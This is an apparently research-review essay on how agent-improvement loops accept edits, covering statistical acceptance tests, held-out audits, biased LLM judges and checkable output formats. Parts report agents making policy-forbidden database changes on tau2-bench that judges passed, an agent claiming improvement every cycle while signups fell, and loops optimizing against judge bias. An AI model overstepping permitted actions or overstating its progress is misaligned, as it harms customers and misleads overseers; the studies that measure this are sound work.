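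The first step is to limit the proposer's feedback from the evaluation set to which candidate the loop kept, if any. The proposer receives no scores or failed items from that set, though it can use a separate development set freely. With eight candidates per round, each round has nine possible outcomes (the loop keeps one of the eight or none), so the number of possible histories is finite. The proposer's next candidates depend on the evaluation items only through the history, so for any given history, an ordinary paired test of those candidates is valid.

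The second step is to divide the 5% error allowance among all the tests that could occur under any history. In round t, after p earlier changes and with K candidates per round, each test gets

δ = 5% / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had a change. Part of δ goes to the test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the gain. If they get half each and K is 8, a candidate in the first round needs 11 straight wins. In round 20, after two changes, it needs 35. With 256 items and versions that differ on 10% of them, there would be only about 26 differing items, so no candidate could pass.

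REUSE therefore needs large evaluation sets, and Sun and colleagues used sets of 2,000 and 10,000 items. For each set size, a small Qwen model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types from map data, in 30 runs of 200 rounds. The researchers measured true gains on 50,000 other examples and called a change false if it brought no gain there.

| Rule | True gain, 2,000 items | Changes per run, 2,000 items | False changes in 30 runs, 2,000 items | True gain, 10,000 items |
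|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of 8 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 |
| McNemar at 5% | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 |
| McNemar, 5% split equally over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE beats the equal split because it uses more of its allowance early, when large improvements are still available. It made no false changes at either size. The greedy rule reached the same true gain, even though almost one in five of its changes were false. Those false changes made it less stable and used up evaluations.

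Many agent loops don't currently meet the conditions for this guarantee. Wahi's system, for example, diagnoses failures on the same cases that later decide whether to keep the edit, so the proposer receives much more information about those cases than the decision alone. Also, few teams have 2,000 labelled cases for an agent.

### Select-then-confirm and the Bayes threshold

Select-then-confirm needs no statistics. The loop chooses the best candidate on half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The luck that helped it win on the first half doesn't carry over to the second. But with 16 items, each half has only eight, and an edit that is exactly as good as the incumbent but scores differently on 10% of items still passes the second half about one time in four.

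The tests so far demand the same evidence whether proposals are usually good or usually bad. Hu and Tang also tried a rule that takes this into account. Let μ be the average true gain of the proposals, s the standard deviation of those true gains, and e the standard error of a measured gain. The best estimate of a candidate's true gain lies between μ and its measured gain. If the measurement errors are independent, that estimate is positive when the measured gain exceeds

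−μe²/s²

In a pilot run with a small model on the TREC question-sorting task, rewrites after the first round changed the true score by an average of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If versions differ on 10% of items, the standard error of the measured difference is 7.9 points with 16 items, and a candidate has to score 11.7 points higher than the incumbent to be worth accepting. With 256 items, the threshold is only 0.7 points. In the first round, most rewrites of the one-sentence instruction were improvements and the average change was +5.6 points, so the threshold is below zero and even a tie is worth accepting. The greedy rule's threshold of zero is best only if the average rewrite neither helps nor harms.

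Hu and Tang's version, which they call a Bayes gate, also allows for errors that all candidates share and requires a positive measured gain. μ and s are hard to estimate. Hu and Tang used pilot runs that scored every candidate on hundreds of extra items, which most teams wouldn't do. A version that estimated the values from the loop's own history did badly, ending 6.2 points below the greedy rule in one setting with three runs.

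### Why the studies disagree

ZayxShawn reports that PACE nearly eliminates false changes while preserving real gains. Hu and Tang's pre-registered study found that none of the stricter rules reliably beat the greedy rule over whole runs. The table gives the average held-out gain in points with 16 selection items, over eight runs per cell:

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar at 5% | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
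|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

The McNemar test scored 7.4 and 12.3 points below the greedy rule on the two TREC settings. It accepted only three changes in all 32 runs, while the greedy rule accepted 69. Averaged over the four settings, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, and neither difference was statistically significant. With 64 items, the McNemar test still trailed the greedy rule on TREC, by about 4 and 6 points, but finished almost 4 points ahead on GSM8K.

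These runs did not include PACE, which would probably have done no better with 16 items because it needs even more wins than the McNemar test. In a smaller exploratory experiment, Hu and Tang tried a similar betting test that adjusts the size of its bets. On TREC with 16 items, it accepted no changes and so gained nothing, while the greedy rule gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points from three changes across three runs, while the greedy rule gained 17.8 points from 13 changes.

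The size of the available gains explains much of the disagreement. ZayxShawn's planted gain was worth 57 to 74 points in a single edit, and the other main experiment had no gain to find, so a strict test correctly accepted the first and rejected nearly every edit in the second. On TREC, the loop had to improve through several smaller steps. First rewrites were typically worth about 5 points, which is less than one item out of 16, and a test that requires five straight wins will miss most of these smaller gains.

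The greedy rule was also a weaker baseline in ZayxShawn's experiments, where it kept changing the agent even when there was nothing to gain. In Hu and Tang's runs, lock-in had probably already made the greedy rule accept fewer changes, so a stricter rule had less to prevent.

Hu and Tang's test of single decisions supports this. They drew fresh items for each decision, so an incumbent whose earlier score was high by luck could not block a candidate. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28, the McNemar test by 0.06 and PACE by 0.02. The Bayes gate did better mainly by accepting less often (8% of the time, compared with 44% for the greedy rule), and more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. With 128 items, the greedy rule was about as good as the others.

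The two papers also differ in what they mainly measure, which is the number of false changes (including edits that do nothing) for ZayxShawn and final accuracy for Hu and Tang. Sun and colleagues measured both, and their greedy loop made 75 false changes without ending up any worse. PACE can therefore prevent many false changes without making the final agent more accurate.

The best rule for accepting edits probably depends most on how well the agent already works. If the prompt is poor and the selection set is tiny, a strict test will block most of the easy early gains. A strict test makes more sense for an agent that already works well, where most edits are harmful or pointless and each change creates more work, such as a new review before deployment. The team then needs a selection set with enough items for a real gain to pass.

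### Auditing the reported gain

Whichever rule a loop uses, its own score remains a poor measure of progress. Hu and Tang recommend a held-out audit, which scores the starting version and the current version on items that the loop never uses for selection. They tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection items, where the average true gain was 6.2 points:

| Estimate of the gain | Average bias | Typical error |
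|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's report, shrunk to allow for luck | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number these loops used for scoring candidates. It removes the average bias and cuts the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still almost as large as the average gain, so a single audit can show that a reported 30-point gain is mostly luck but can't distinguish a 3-point gain from no gain. Hu and Tang estimate that an audit needs a few hundred items to detect gains of a few points.

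A loop can shrink its reported gain without further evaluation by using its own records to estimate how much of each winner's lead is luck. This correction works on average but was off by as much as 8.5 points within a single setting. Loops with 256 selection items needed the 64-item audit less, because their own reports had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the audit. Those reports still overstated the gain by 1.8 points on average.

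The audit is unbiased only if nobody uses it to make choices. If a team runs the loop ten times and deploys the version with the best audit score, the audit items have become a selection set, and that score is subject to the winner's curse too.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is how to report a result after a search has reused its benchmark items. Hu and Tang say their method, SIREN, measures how much the search's score overstates performance and gives valid uncertainty estimates for the whole process of tuning and then deploying. It relies on held-out splits and assumes that the search ends in a fixed shortlist and that the final choice from it is stable. SIREN corrects the result a team reports after the search, whereas PACE, SAGE and REUSE change which versions the loop keeps during the search.

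## Evaluators that are consistent and wrong

Stricter acceptance rules protect a loop from lucky scores, but they can't correct an evaluator that makes the same mistake every time. A larger selection set doesn't help, nor does a held-out audit scored by the same evaluator. Several studies from 2026 found that some LLM judges almost always repeated their verdicts but were often wrong.

### How repeats make a wrong score look certain

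Averaging reduces jitter but not bias, so the expected squared error of m averaged scorings, bias² + σ²/m, never falls below bias². The average can still look very precise. Suppose a response is truly worth 60 out of 100, a judge overrates it by 9.5 points on average, and single scorings have a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points:

| Scorings averaged | Typical error | 95% interval around an average score of 69.5 | Chance that the interval contains 60 |
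|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 59.7 to 79.3 | 52% |
| 4 | 9.8 | 64.6 to 74.4 | 3% |
| 25 | 9.6 | 67.5 to 71.5 | almost 0 |

The interval reflects only how much the judge's scores vary, so it narrows with repeated scoring while the error hardly changes. Someone who scored the response only once would at least know the result was uncertain.

A bias of 9.5 points is realistic. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people and two small open models scored 300 responses written by a version of GPT-2. Qwen2.5-7B gave 92.3% of the responses the same score all three times, but overrated the responses by 9.5 points on average. LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent, at 97.3%, but overrated them by 23.0 points.

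Subtracting those averages from the scores wouldn't fix the judges. Their scores correlated at only 0.34 and 0.28 with the average human rating, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. The bias must therefore have varied a lot between responses. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because their ratings matched very closely. Both judges are small and dated, though, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models.

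### What agreement with people measures

The usual check on a judge's correctness is how often it agrees with human verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured this for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79 to 85% of comparisons, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, and on average kappa was 38.6 points below plain agreement.

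Chance probably explains less than half of the gap between plain agreement and kappa. If two verdicts are equally common, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, not the reported 0.51. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them, so much of the gap may come from the judges' difficulty with ties.

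An evaluator's agreement on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest value above 0.95 but a strong position bias, meaning that its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. The well-known length bias has become very small, at least with the single judging prompt in this study. Answer length had almost no correlation with the verdict for any of the 21 judges.

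### A judge that passed forbidden changes

In tau2-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. A written policy states which changes it may make. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent did every task three times in each of four set-ups, for a total of 2,160 conversations, or episodes.

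The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. A deployed service has no such key, so Im also had GPT-4.1-mini judge each episode from its transcript. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

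To check the benchmark, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing any evaluator's verdict. When the sample was weighted to represent all the episodes, the benchmark matched their labels on task correctness 81.8% of the time and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. A rule that passed every episode would have matched them 56.8% of the time. Jitter explained almost none of the judge's poor result, since using one verdict instead of two changed its agreement by less than 2 percentage points.

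In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a change it shouldn't have. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancels it anyway. The conversation ends politely and the judge passes it. The judge passed all 11 episodes when it received a shortened transcript and 10 when it received the full one. With the policy added to its prompt, it passed all 11 with either transcript.

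Im compared the judge with a simple rule that checks whether the task calls for a database change and whether one happened. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could hardly have missed them, because Im counts a change as forbidden only when the answer key calls for none. The rule also uses the answer key, which the judge never saw. It caught only 24 of the 53 episodes in which the agent made any wrong decision about changing data. In most of the others, the task did call for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

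Stronger judges made different errors. All the judges in this table read full transcripts:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected 73% of the fully correct episodes, so a retry loop using it would send back most correct work. Without the policy, it was the most accurate judge in the study but slightly less steady than the others, so choosing the steadiest judge would have meant choosing a less accurate one. GPT-5.6 Sol's two verdicts differed in 11 of 240 cases across both prompts, compared with 4 of 240 for GPT-4.1-mini.

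Consistent false rejections also occurred. In some set-ups, another model checked each database change before the agent made it, but this checker saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status came at character 950 of a tool's reply. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation of the status, and the episode ended without the change. More retries could not have helped, because the checker never received the status. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of episodes without the checks, and adding the checks did not significantly reduce them.

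### Giving the evaluator better evidence

The judge may have erred on tau2-bench partly because it worked from transcripts. A transcript shows what the agent said and which tools it called, while the benchmark checks what the database contains afterwards. *Veritas* (2026) describes an automatically written checker for the same benchmark that accepted a run because the customer's date of birth appeared in the dialogue, although the database recorded no identity check.

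*ProductWebBench* (2026) gave an LLM judge the same evidence that a rule-based check of websites had used. The judge and the rules agreed on 97.7% of 555 verdicts, far more than the judge and the benchmark did in Im's study. But both rejected most of the websites, and these easy rejections raise the agreement rate. The rules had rejected 13 of the 47 cases that the judge passed. A loop that stops at the judge's first pass would therefore, more than a quarter of the time, accept something that the rules reject.

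*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) proposes that the evaluator should run as a separate process and read the state of the world directly, for example from databases, web analytics and signup records, without relying on the agent's account at all. If nothing has improved, the evaluator writes a rejection that the agent has to read at the start of the next cycle.

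Park and Choi were motivated by a consumer web service that ran an agent loop for six weeks. The loop judged its own work by whether each cycle produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Because this was one uncontrolled case, they also ran a small experiment.

An agent edited a signup page for a simulated website, and a program calculated the number of signups from four features: whether the page had a clear call to action, its file size, the length of its text and the number of steps. The agent could not reach this program. Park and Choi tested three evaluators, each in three runs of six cycles. The first trusted the agent's own claim of improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the page and every edit, with instructions to reject by default. The third accepted an edit only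 if simulated signups rose. The counts below follow from the reported rates:

| Evaluator | Accepted edits that didn't help | Helpful edits rejected | Final signups (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 10 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| LLM judge | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, so trusting it meant accepting every edit. In one run, its first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. Its next three, including a testimonial and some social proof, lowered them to 91, but the loop recorded all six edits as improvements.

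The errors of the first two evaluators were measured, but the zeros in the last row are true by definition, because that evaluator used the same number that defined a helpful edit. With so few edits, the judge's 4 in 9 is statistically indistinguishable from the 10 in 18 for the agent's claims. Park and Choi also changed their main definition after registering it. The original counted only accepted edits with exactly zero effect, and by that measure all three evaluators would have made no errors, because every unhelpful edit they accepted did harm.

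A control task better supports the idea that evidence was the problem. In this task, the page had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading it, such as an email field and exactly three steps. The same judge accepted no unhelpful edits. The loop that relied on the agent's claims again accepted every edit, and half of them were unhelpful. In a further test, the signup-based evaluator returned its verdict without any numbers, and final signups were almost as high (110.0), so the agent seems to have benefited mainly from having its bad edits blocked. Park and Choi did not test the rest of their design, such as logs that the agent can only add to.

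A reward based on the state of the world can also be wrong. One edit removed the email verification step, and simulated signups rose by 7. The judge had reasonably objected that the change would let in unverified accounts, but the experiment counts it among the three helpful edits that the judge wrongly rejected.

Real signups would also be noisy. The simulation reused the same random draws in every cycle, so the same page always got the same number of signups. On a real website, detecting a rise in the signup rate from 10% to 11% with 80% probability takes about 15,000 visitors to each version. A small service might need months to compare two versions, and its loop would need the same statistical tests as any other.

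### The case for noisy evaluators

Mishler argues in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that judges making this many mistakes on single outputs can still be useful in loops. A loop that chooses between agents only needs the better agent to have the higher average score, whereas a guardrail has to judge each output correctly.

When many outputs contribute to the average, the difference between the average scores of agents A and B approaches

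(Q_A − Q_B) + (B_A − B_B)

where Q is an agent's average true quality and B is the evaluator's average bias on its outputs. Jitter disappears from the comparison, and so does any bias that the agents share. A judge that overrates everything by 23 points can still rank them perfectly. Even unequal biases do no harm unless they favour the worse agent by more than its true disadvantage.

Mishler tested this on five tasks whose results a program could measure. Each task had 25 agents, which differed in their prompts and models, with 50 runs per agent:

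| Task | Correlation with true results, single outputs | Same, agent averages | Pairs of agents ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Data extraction (NER) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Data extraction (NDA) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

The Wordle evaluator ranked the agents well, although it was poor at judging which of a single agent's games had gone better. This is strong evidence against rejecting an evaluator just because it is unreliable on single outputs. It also fits the reinforcement learning results, in which random errors largely cancelled out over thousands of rewards.

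The test was easier for the evaluators than many loops would be. An LLM wrote the evaluators using training examples that included the true results, which teams using a judge often don't have. The agents ran on different models, so some of the gaps between them were probably large, whereas a loop usually compares an agent with a slightly edited copy. Mishler notes that detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many samples. The true results also came from the same 50 runs that the evaluators scored, so a lucky set of runs could raise both averages. Mishler's employer, TensorZero, builds software for improving LLM applications and has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

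Im's results show that the condition on bias can be hard to meet. The judge on tau2-bench passed 98.5% of the episodes that the benchmark passed and 92.3% of those that the benchmark failed. If those rates stay the same, an agent that succeeds on 10 more episodes per 100 would score only 0.6 points higher with this judge. Detecting that improvement with 80% probability would take about 17,000 episodes per agent version with the judge, compared with about 400 with the benchmark's scoring.

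A small change in bias would then outweigh the real gain. Suppose another edit makes the agent sound more reassuring without helping it solve more tasks, so that the judge passes 94% of its failed episodes. The agent's score rises by 0.8 points, and the judge ranks this edit above the one that solved 10 more tasks in every 100. Running more episodes would only make this wrong ranking clearer. Mishler acknowledges this problem and gives a similar example, in which an evaluator favours polished outputs.

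### What happens when the loop optimizes against the bias

Mishler's agents were a fixed set that nobody had selected with the evaluator. A loop repeatedly selects the highest-scoring candidate, so it tends to pick candidates that the judge overrates as well as good ones. Suppose the true gains of four candidates and the judge's biases on them each have a standard deviation of 3 points. Even with unlimited test items, the winner appears 4.4 points better than the average candidate, but only 2.2 of those points are real. If the same judge scored held-out items, the winner would still appear 4.4 points better.

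The next round starts from a version that the judge already scores highly, and the proposer may learn from the judge's feedback what else raises the score. Something similar may have happened when training on rewards from an LLM judge left a Llama model less accurate than before.

*Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) studies how an evaluator's preferences spread to the agents that learn from its feedback, which it calls preference coupling. It tests calibration, which adjusts the evaluator's stated confidence to match how often it is right. When agents learned from calibrated confidence instead of pass/fail verdicts, the coupling fell by 23 to 31%, so most of it remained. Weaker coupling also doesn't by itself mean the agents do better work.

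Another approach is to improve the judge's rubric automatically using agent runs with known results, as Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. On new runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, the rate of false acceptances fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of three runs. This is a reduction of about a third, although they describe it as roughly half. Overall agreement with the true results did not improve significantly.

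A team that wants to rely on averages can test Mishler's condition by comparing the judge's measured gain with the real gain on a sample of tasks where people or a database can establish the true result. The test has to include prompt versions that the loop has already selected, because a judge that ranks the first few prompts correctly may fail on prompts that the loop has optimized against it for 20 rounds.

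## Outputs that a program can check

A judge's bias does less harm when the judge has less to decide. That depends largely on the form of the actor's output, because a program can compare two clause numbers but not two paragraphs of legal advice.

If the agent writes free prose, the judge has to decide everything, including which faults matter. One clause in Wahi's contracts had a 36-month initial term that broke the policy and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. A program that compared only the clause number and the verdict would have passed the answer.

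### Turning a contract review into fields

Suppose an agent writes: "Section 7.2 is a concern, since a three-year commitment goes beyond what the policy allows." An output contract, which specifies the form and fields of the output, could require the same finding like this:

```
clause:   "7.2"
quote:    "an initial term of thirty-six (36) months"
reason:   "The policy limits the initial term to 12 months."
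verdict:  "violates"
```

A program can then check most of it:

| Field | Check on any contract | Check when a reviewer has labelled the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Clause number | `clause in contract` | `clause == label.clause` |
| Quote | `clean(quote) in clean(contract[clause])` | `overlap(quote, label.quote) >= 0.5` |
| Verdict | `verdict in {"violates", "complies"}` | `verdict == label.verdict` |
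| Reason | `reason != ""` | a judge compares it with the reviewer's reason |

The checks in the middle column work on contracts that nobody has reviewed. They catch invented clause numbers and quotations, but checking whether the verdict is right requires the reviewer's label.

The quote is the hardest field to check well. The 0.5 threshold comes from Wahi's system, where it wrongly rejected short but correct quotations. Agents also joined parts of a long provision with an ellipsis, and an exact search would reject those quotations too. The output contract can avoid this problem by requiring a list of exact fragments, which the program looks up one at a time.

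Only the reason still needs a judge, and the judge can get it wrong. In one of Wahi's cases, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent explained that the contractor couldn't control revenue, while the reviewer had written that the target belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent's reason because it lacked an expected phrase. If each field is scored separately, this kind of error doesn't affect the scores for the verdict and the quote. The output contract could also require the number of the policy rule that the clause breaks, which the program could check too.

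### From generation to execution

An output contract lists the fields, their types and the values they may take. It can also link fields, for example by requiring a quote whenever the verdict is "violates". It needs a value for every answer that could be right. If some clauses are unclear, a contract that allows only "violates" and "complies" forces a wrong answer for those clauses.

The actor may not follow a format specified only in its prompt. Constrained generation enforces the format while the model writes. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the model is about to fill in the verdict and gives "violates" a probability of 0.48, "complies" 0.32 and "This" 0.20. The software rules out "This", and the other two rise to 0.60 and 0.40.

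A parser then turns the text into fields, and normalisation rewrites equivalent values in one form. "3 years" becomes "36 months", curly quotation marks become straight ones, and runs of spaces and line breaks become single spaces. The program can sort a list of flagged clauses, because their order doesn't matter, but it shouldn't sort the steps of a procedure. It also shouldn't treat "30 days" and "one month" as equivalent, since they can be different deadlines.

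Some answers can be written in too many equivalent forms for a program to check reliably. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used an algebra program to compare mathematical answers, but it missed correct answers written in different markup, so they switched to an LLM judge for that task.

After the field checks, a program can sometimes test what the output does. It can run tests in a repository after an agent changes the code. It can also compare a database before and after a customer-service agent's conversation. The simple rule that caught every forbidden change on tau2-bench made this comparison. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. These checks can still test the wrong thing, but they don't depend on how convincingly the agent describes its work.

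### Malformed, wrong or not scored

A failed check can mean that the output is malformed, that it is wrong, or that the evaluator itself failed. A single score of 0 for all of these hides what the loop should do next:

| Result | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The verdict field is missing | Return the parsing error and ask for the same answer in the right form |
| Wrong output | The verdict is "complies" for a clause that breaks the policy | Count a failure and retry the task |
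| Evaluator failure | The judge's interface times out | Run the evaluator again on the same output |

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) gives an extreme example of malformed output. GPT-4o solved school mathematics problems under a prompt that asked for JSON, a common text format for named fields. None of its responses were valid JSON, because it wrapped them in the marks that display text as code. When a more tolerant parser read the responses, 95.7% of the answers were right. A loop that scored every response 0 might rewrite the agent's mathematical instructions when only the wrapping needed to change.

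Evaluator failures can reverse a comparison. Suppose the incumbent solves 60 of 100 tasks and the candidate solves 70, but the evaluator times out on a random 20 of the candidate's outputs. If time-outs count as failures, the candidate scores about 56% and the loop rejects it. Excluding them gives the correct 70%, but only because they were random. If a version solves 60 tasks and the evaluator times out on 20 of its wrong outputs, excluding those raises its score from 60% to 75%. It is safer to rerun the evaluator and make no decision if many verdicts are still missing.

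### A broken prompt that won and a correct one that lost

Two cases from Wahi's loops show what happens when these results share a score. In the first, an early prototype tuned an LLM judge of code quality. The judge was the actor, and a program evaluated it by comparing its ratings with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Another model proposed changes to the judge's prompt.

One proposed change replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". With no rubric, the judge returned prose without any of the expected fields. The parser hit an error on each response and silently filled in a score of 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

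A constant rating of 3 can have a lower average error than real judgments because 3 is the middle of the scale. Suppose engineers rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the programs perfectly but has an average error of 1. A constant 3 has an average error of 0.67, although it contains no information about the programs. In Wahi's loop, the original judge gave many 4s and 5s, while the human ratings were lower on average.

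The parser should have reported a missing score. A rule that accepts a prompt only if, say, at least 95% of its responses contain valid scores would have rejected this prompt immediately.

In the second case, an edit changed the requested output from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The agent followed the new instruction and returned valid JSON with correct classifications. But the scoring script crashed because it called `.get()`, which looks up a field by name, and a list has no named fields. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the edit received a pass rate of 0% and the loop undid it.

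The parser would fill in the same 3s on every run, and the script would crash every time it got a list, so neither error was jitter.

### Letting a program overrule the judge

Wahi's later system tests each edit and rejects it if the prompt no longer parses or its declared output format has changed, so it would still reject the edit in the second case. But it would also give the reason, so the drafting model could propose the same improvement in the old format.

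That is one of four mechanical checks that every edit must pass. The others reject an edit if it:

- adds more than one example;
- changes more than two instructions (five if the diagnosing model has called for a larger restructuring);
- tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.

The LLM grader reads only the edits that pass the mechanical checks, and it can still reject them. Wahi argues for this order because the grader reads text written to persuade it, and such text has no effect on a rule that counts examples. Running the checks first also saves money, because they cost almost nothing.

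Wahi's log gives these reasons for the 13 rejections and reversions:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the loop applied the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a planted case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The total in the log makes the evidence for the veto look stronger than it is. The placeholder entry seems to be the incident above, and Wahi says elsewhere that the loop accepted the placeholder until a person noticed. The two edits with too many examples came from a conflict between Wahi's two rule files, so rejecting them may have prevented no harm. The mechanical checks run before the grader sees an edit, so the log doesn't show how often the grader would have approved something they stopped. The six reversions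 are the clearest successes, but they came from measuring the agent again, not from the mechanical checks. Wahi also didn't run the system without the checks for comparison.

A veto also makes a check's false rejections final. If a mechanical check fails 10% of good outputs and a judge independently fails 10%, requiring both to approve rejects 19% of good outputs. A veto therefore suits checks that good outputs almost never fail, such as whether the cited clause exists, but would be a poor choice for the 0.5 overlap threshold.

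### What a strict format costs

Asking a model for a strict format can make its answers worse. This concern became prominent in 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported lower accuracy for structured answers. The company dottxt, which makes constrained-generation software, replied that the comparison was unfair. Studies from 2026 use newer models and separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it.

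Lee and colleagues compared answers in free text with answers in one of four formats, including JSON, on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Six models with publicly available weights averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so it removed most formatting failures with a fairly small further loss of accuracy.

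Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt only requested a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another format for named fields. It often filled the answer field with a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Enforcing JSON caused no such loss, so a test with one format is weak evidence about another.

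*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Across three models, requesting JSON changed scores by between +5.7 and -3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues found that enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 2 points on average, so the two studies roughly agree on the only model both tested. Much of their apparent conflict about enforcement comes from the Llama model, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

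Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement doesn't hurt at all in a fair comparison. They prove this for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, provided the format allows the correct answer. If p is the probability that the model writes the correct answer without enforcement, its probability with enforcement is

p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No Z can exceed 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. In the earlier example, Z is 0.80, and the probability of "violates" rises from 0.48 to 0.60.

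The proof doesn't apply when the format also covers the reasoning, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, because enforcement can then change the reasoning. The studies also scored malformed answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from a malformed response and gave credit if it was right. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer their program couldn't extract as wrong, so enforcement raised scores whenever it repaired the form of a correct answer. Both choices are reasonable, but the first measures whether the model can solve the task and the second measures whether other software can use the result.

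Enforcement can help more if it also rules out impossible answers. One of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks was to join the last letters of four names, so they allowed only four-letter answers. Together with the format constraint, this raised the accuracy of one small Qwen model from 62.9% to 68.7%. In a contract review, the software could allow only clause numbers that exist in the contract, but the model could still choose the wrong clause. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of this result, a "wrong answer, valid schema", especially in small models that need some of their limited capacity to follow the format.

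Most of the loss in accuracy is avoidable if the model answers freely first and then converts its answer to the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this two-step method was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2, but it used roughly twice as many tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tried a similar method on school mathematics and counted only answers that were both correct and valid JSON. A model with 1 billion parameters improved from 15.2% to 39.0%, and one with 1.5 billion improved from 49.4% to 73.9%.

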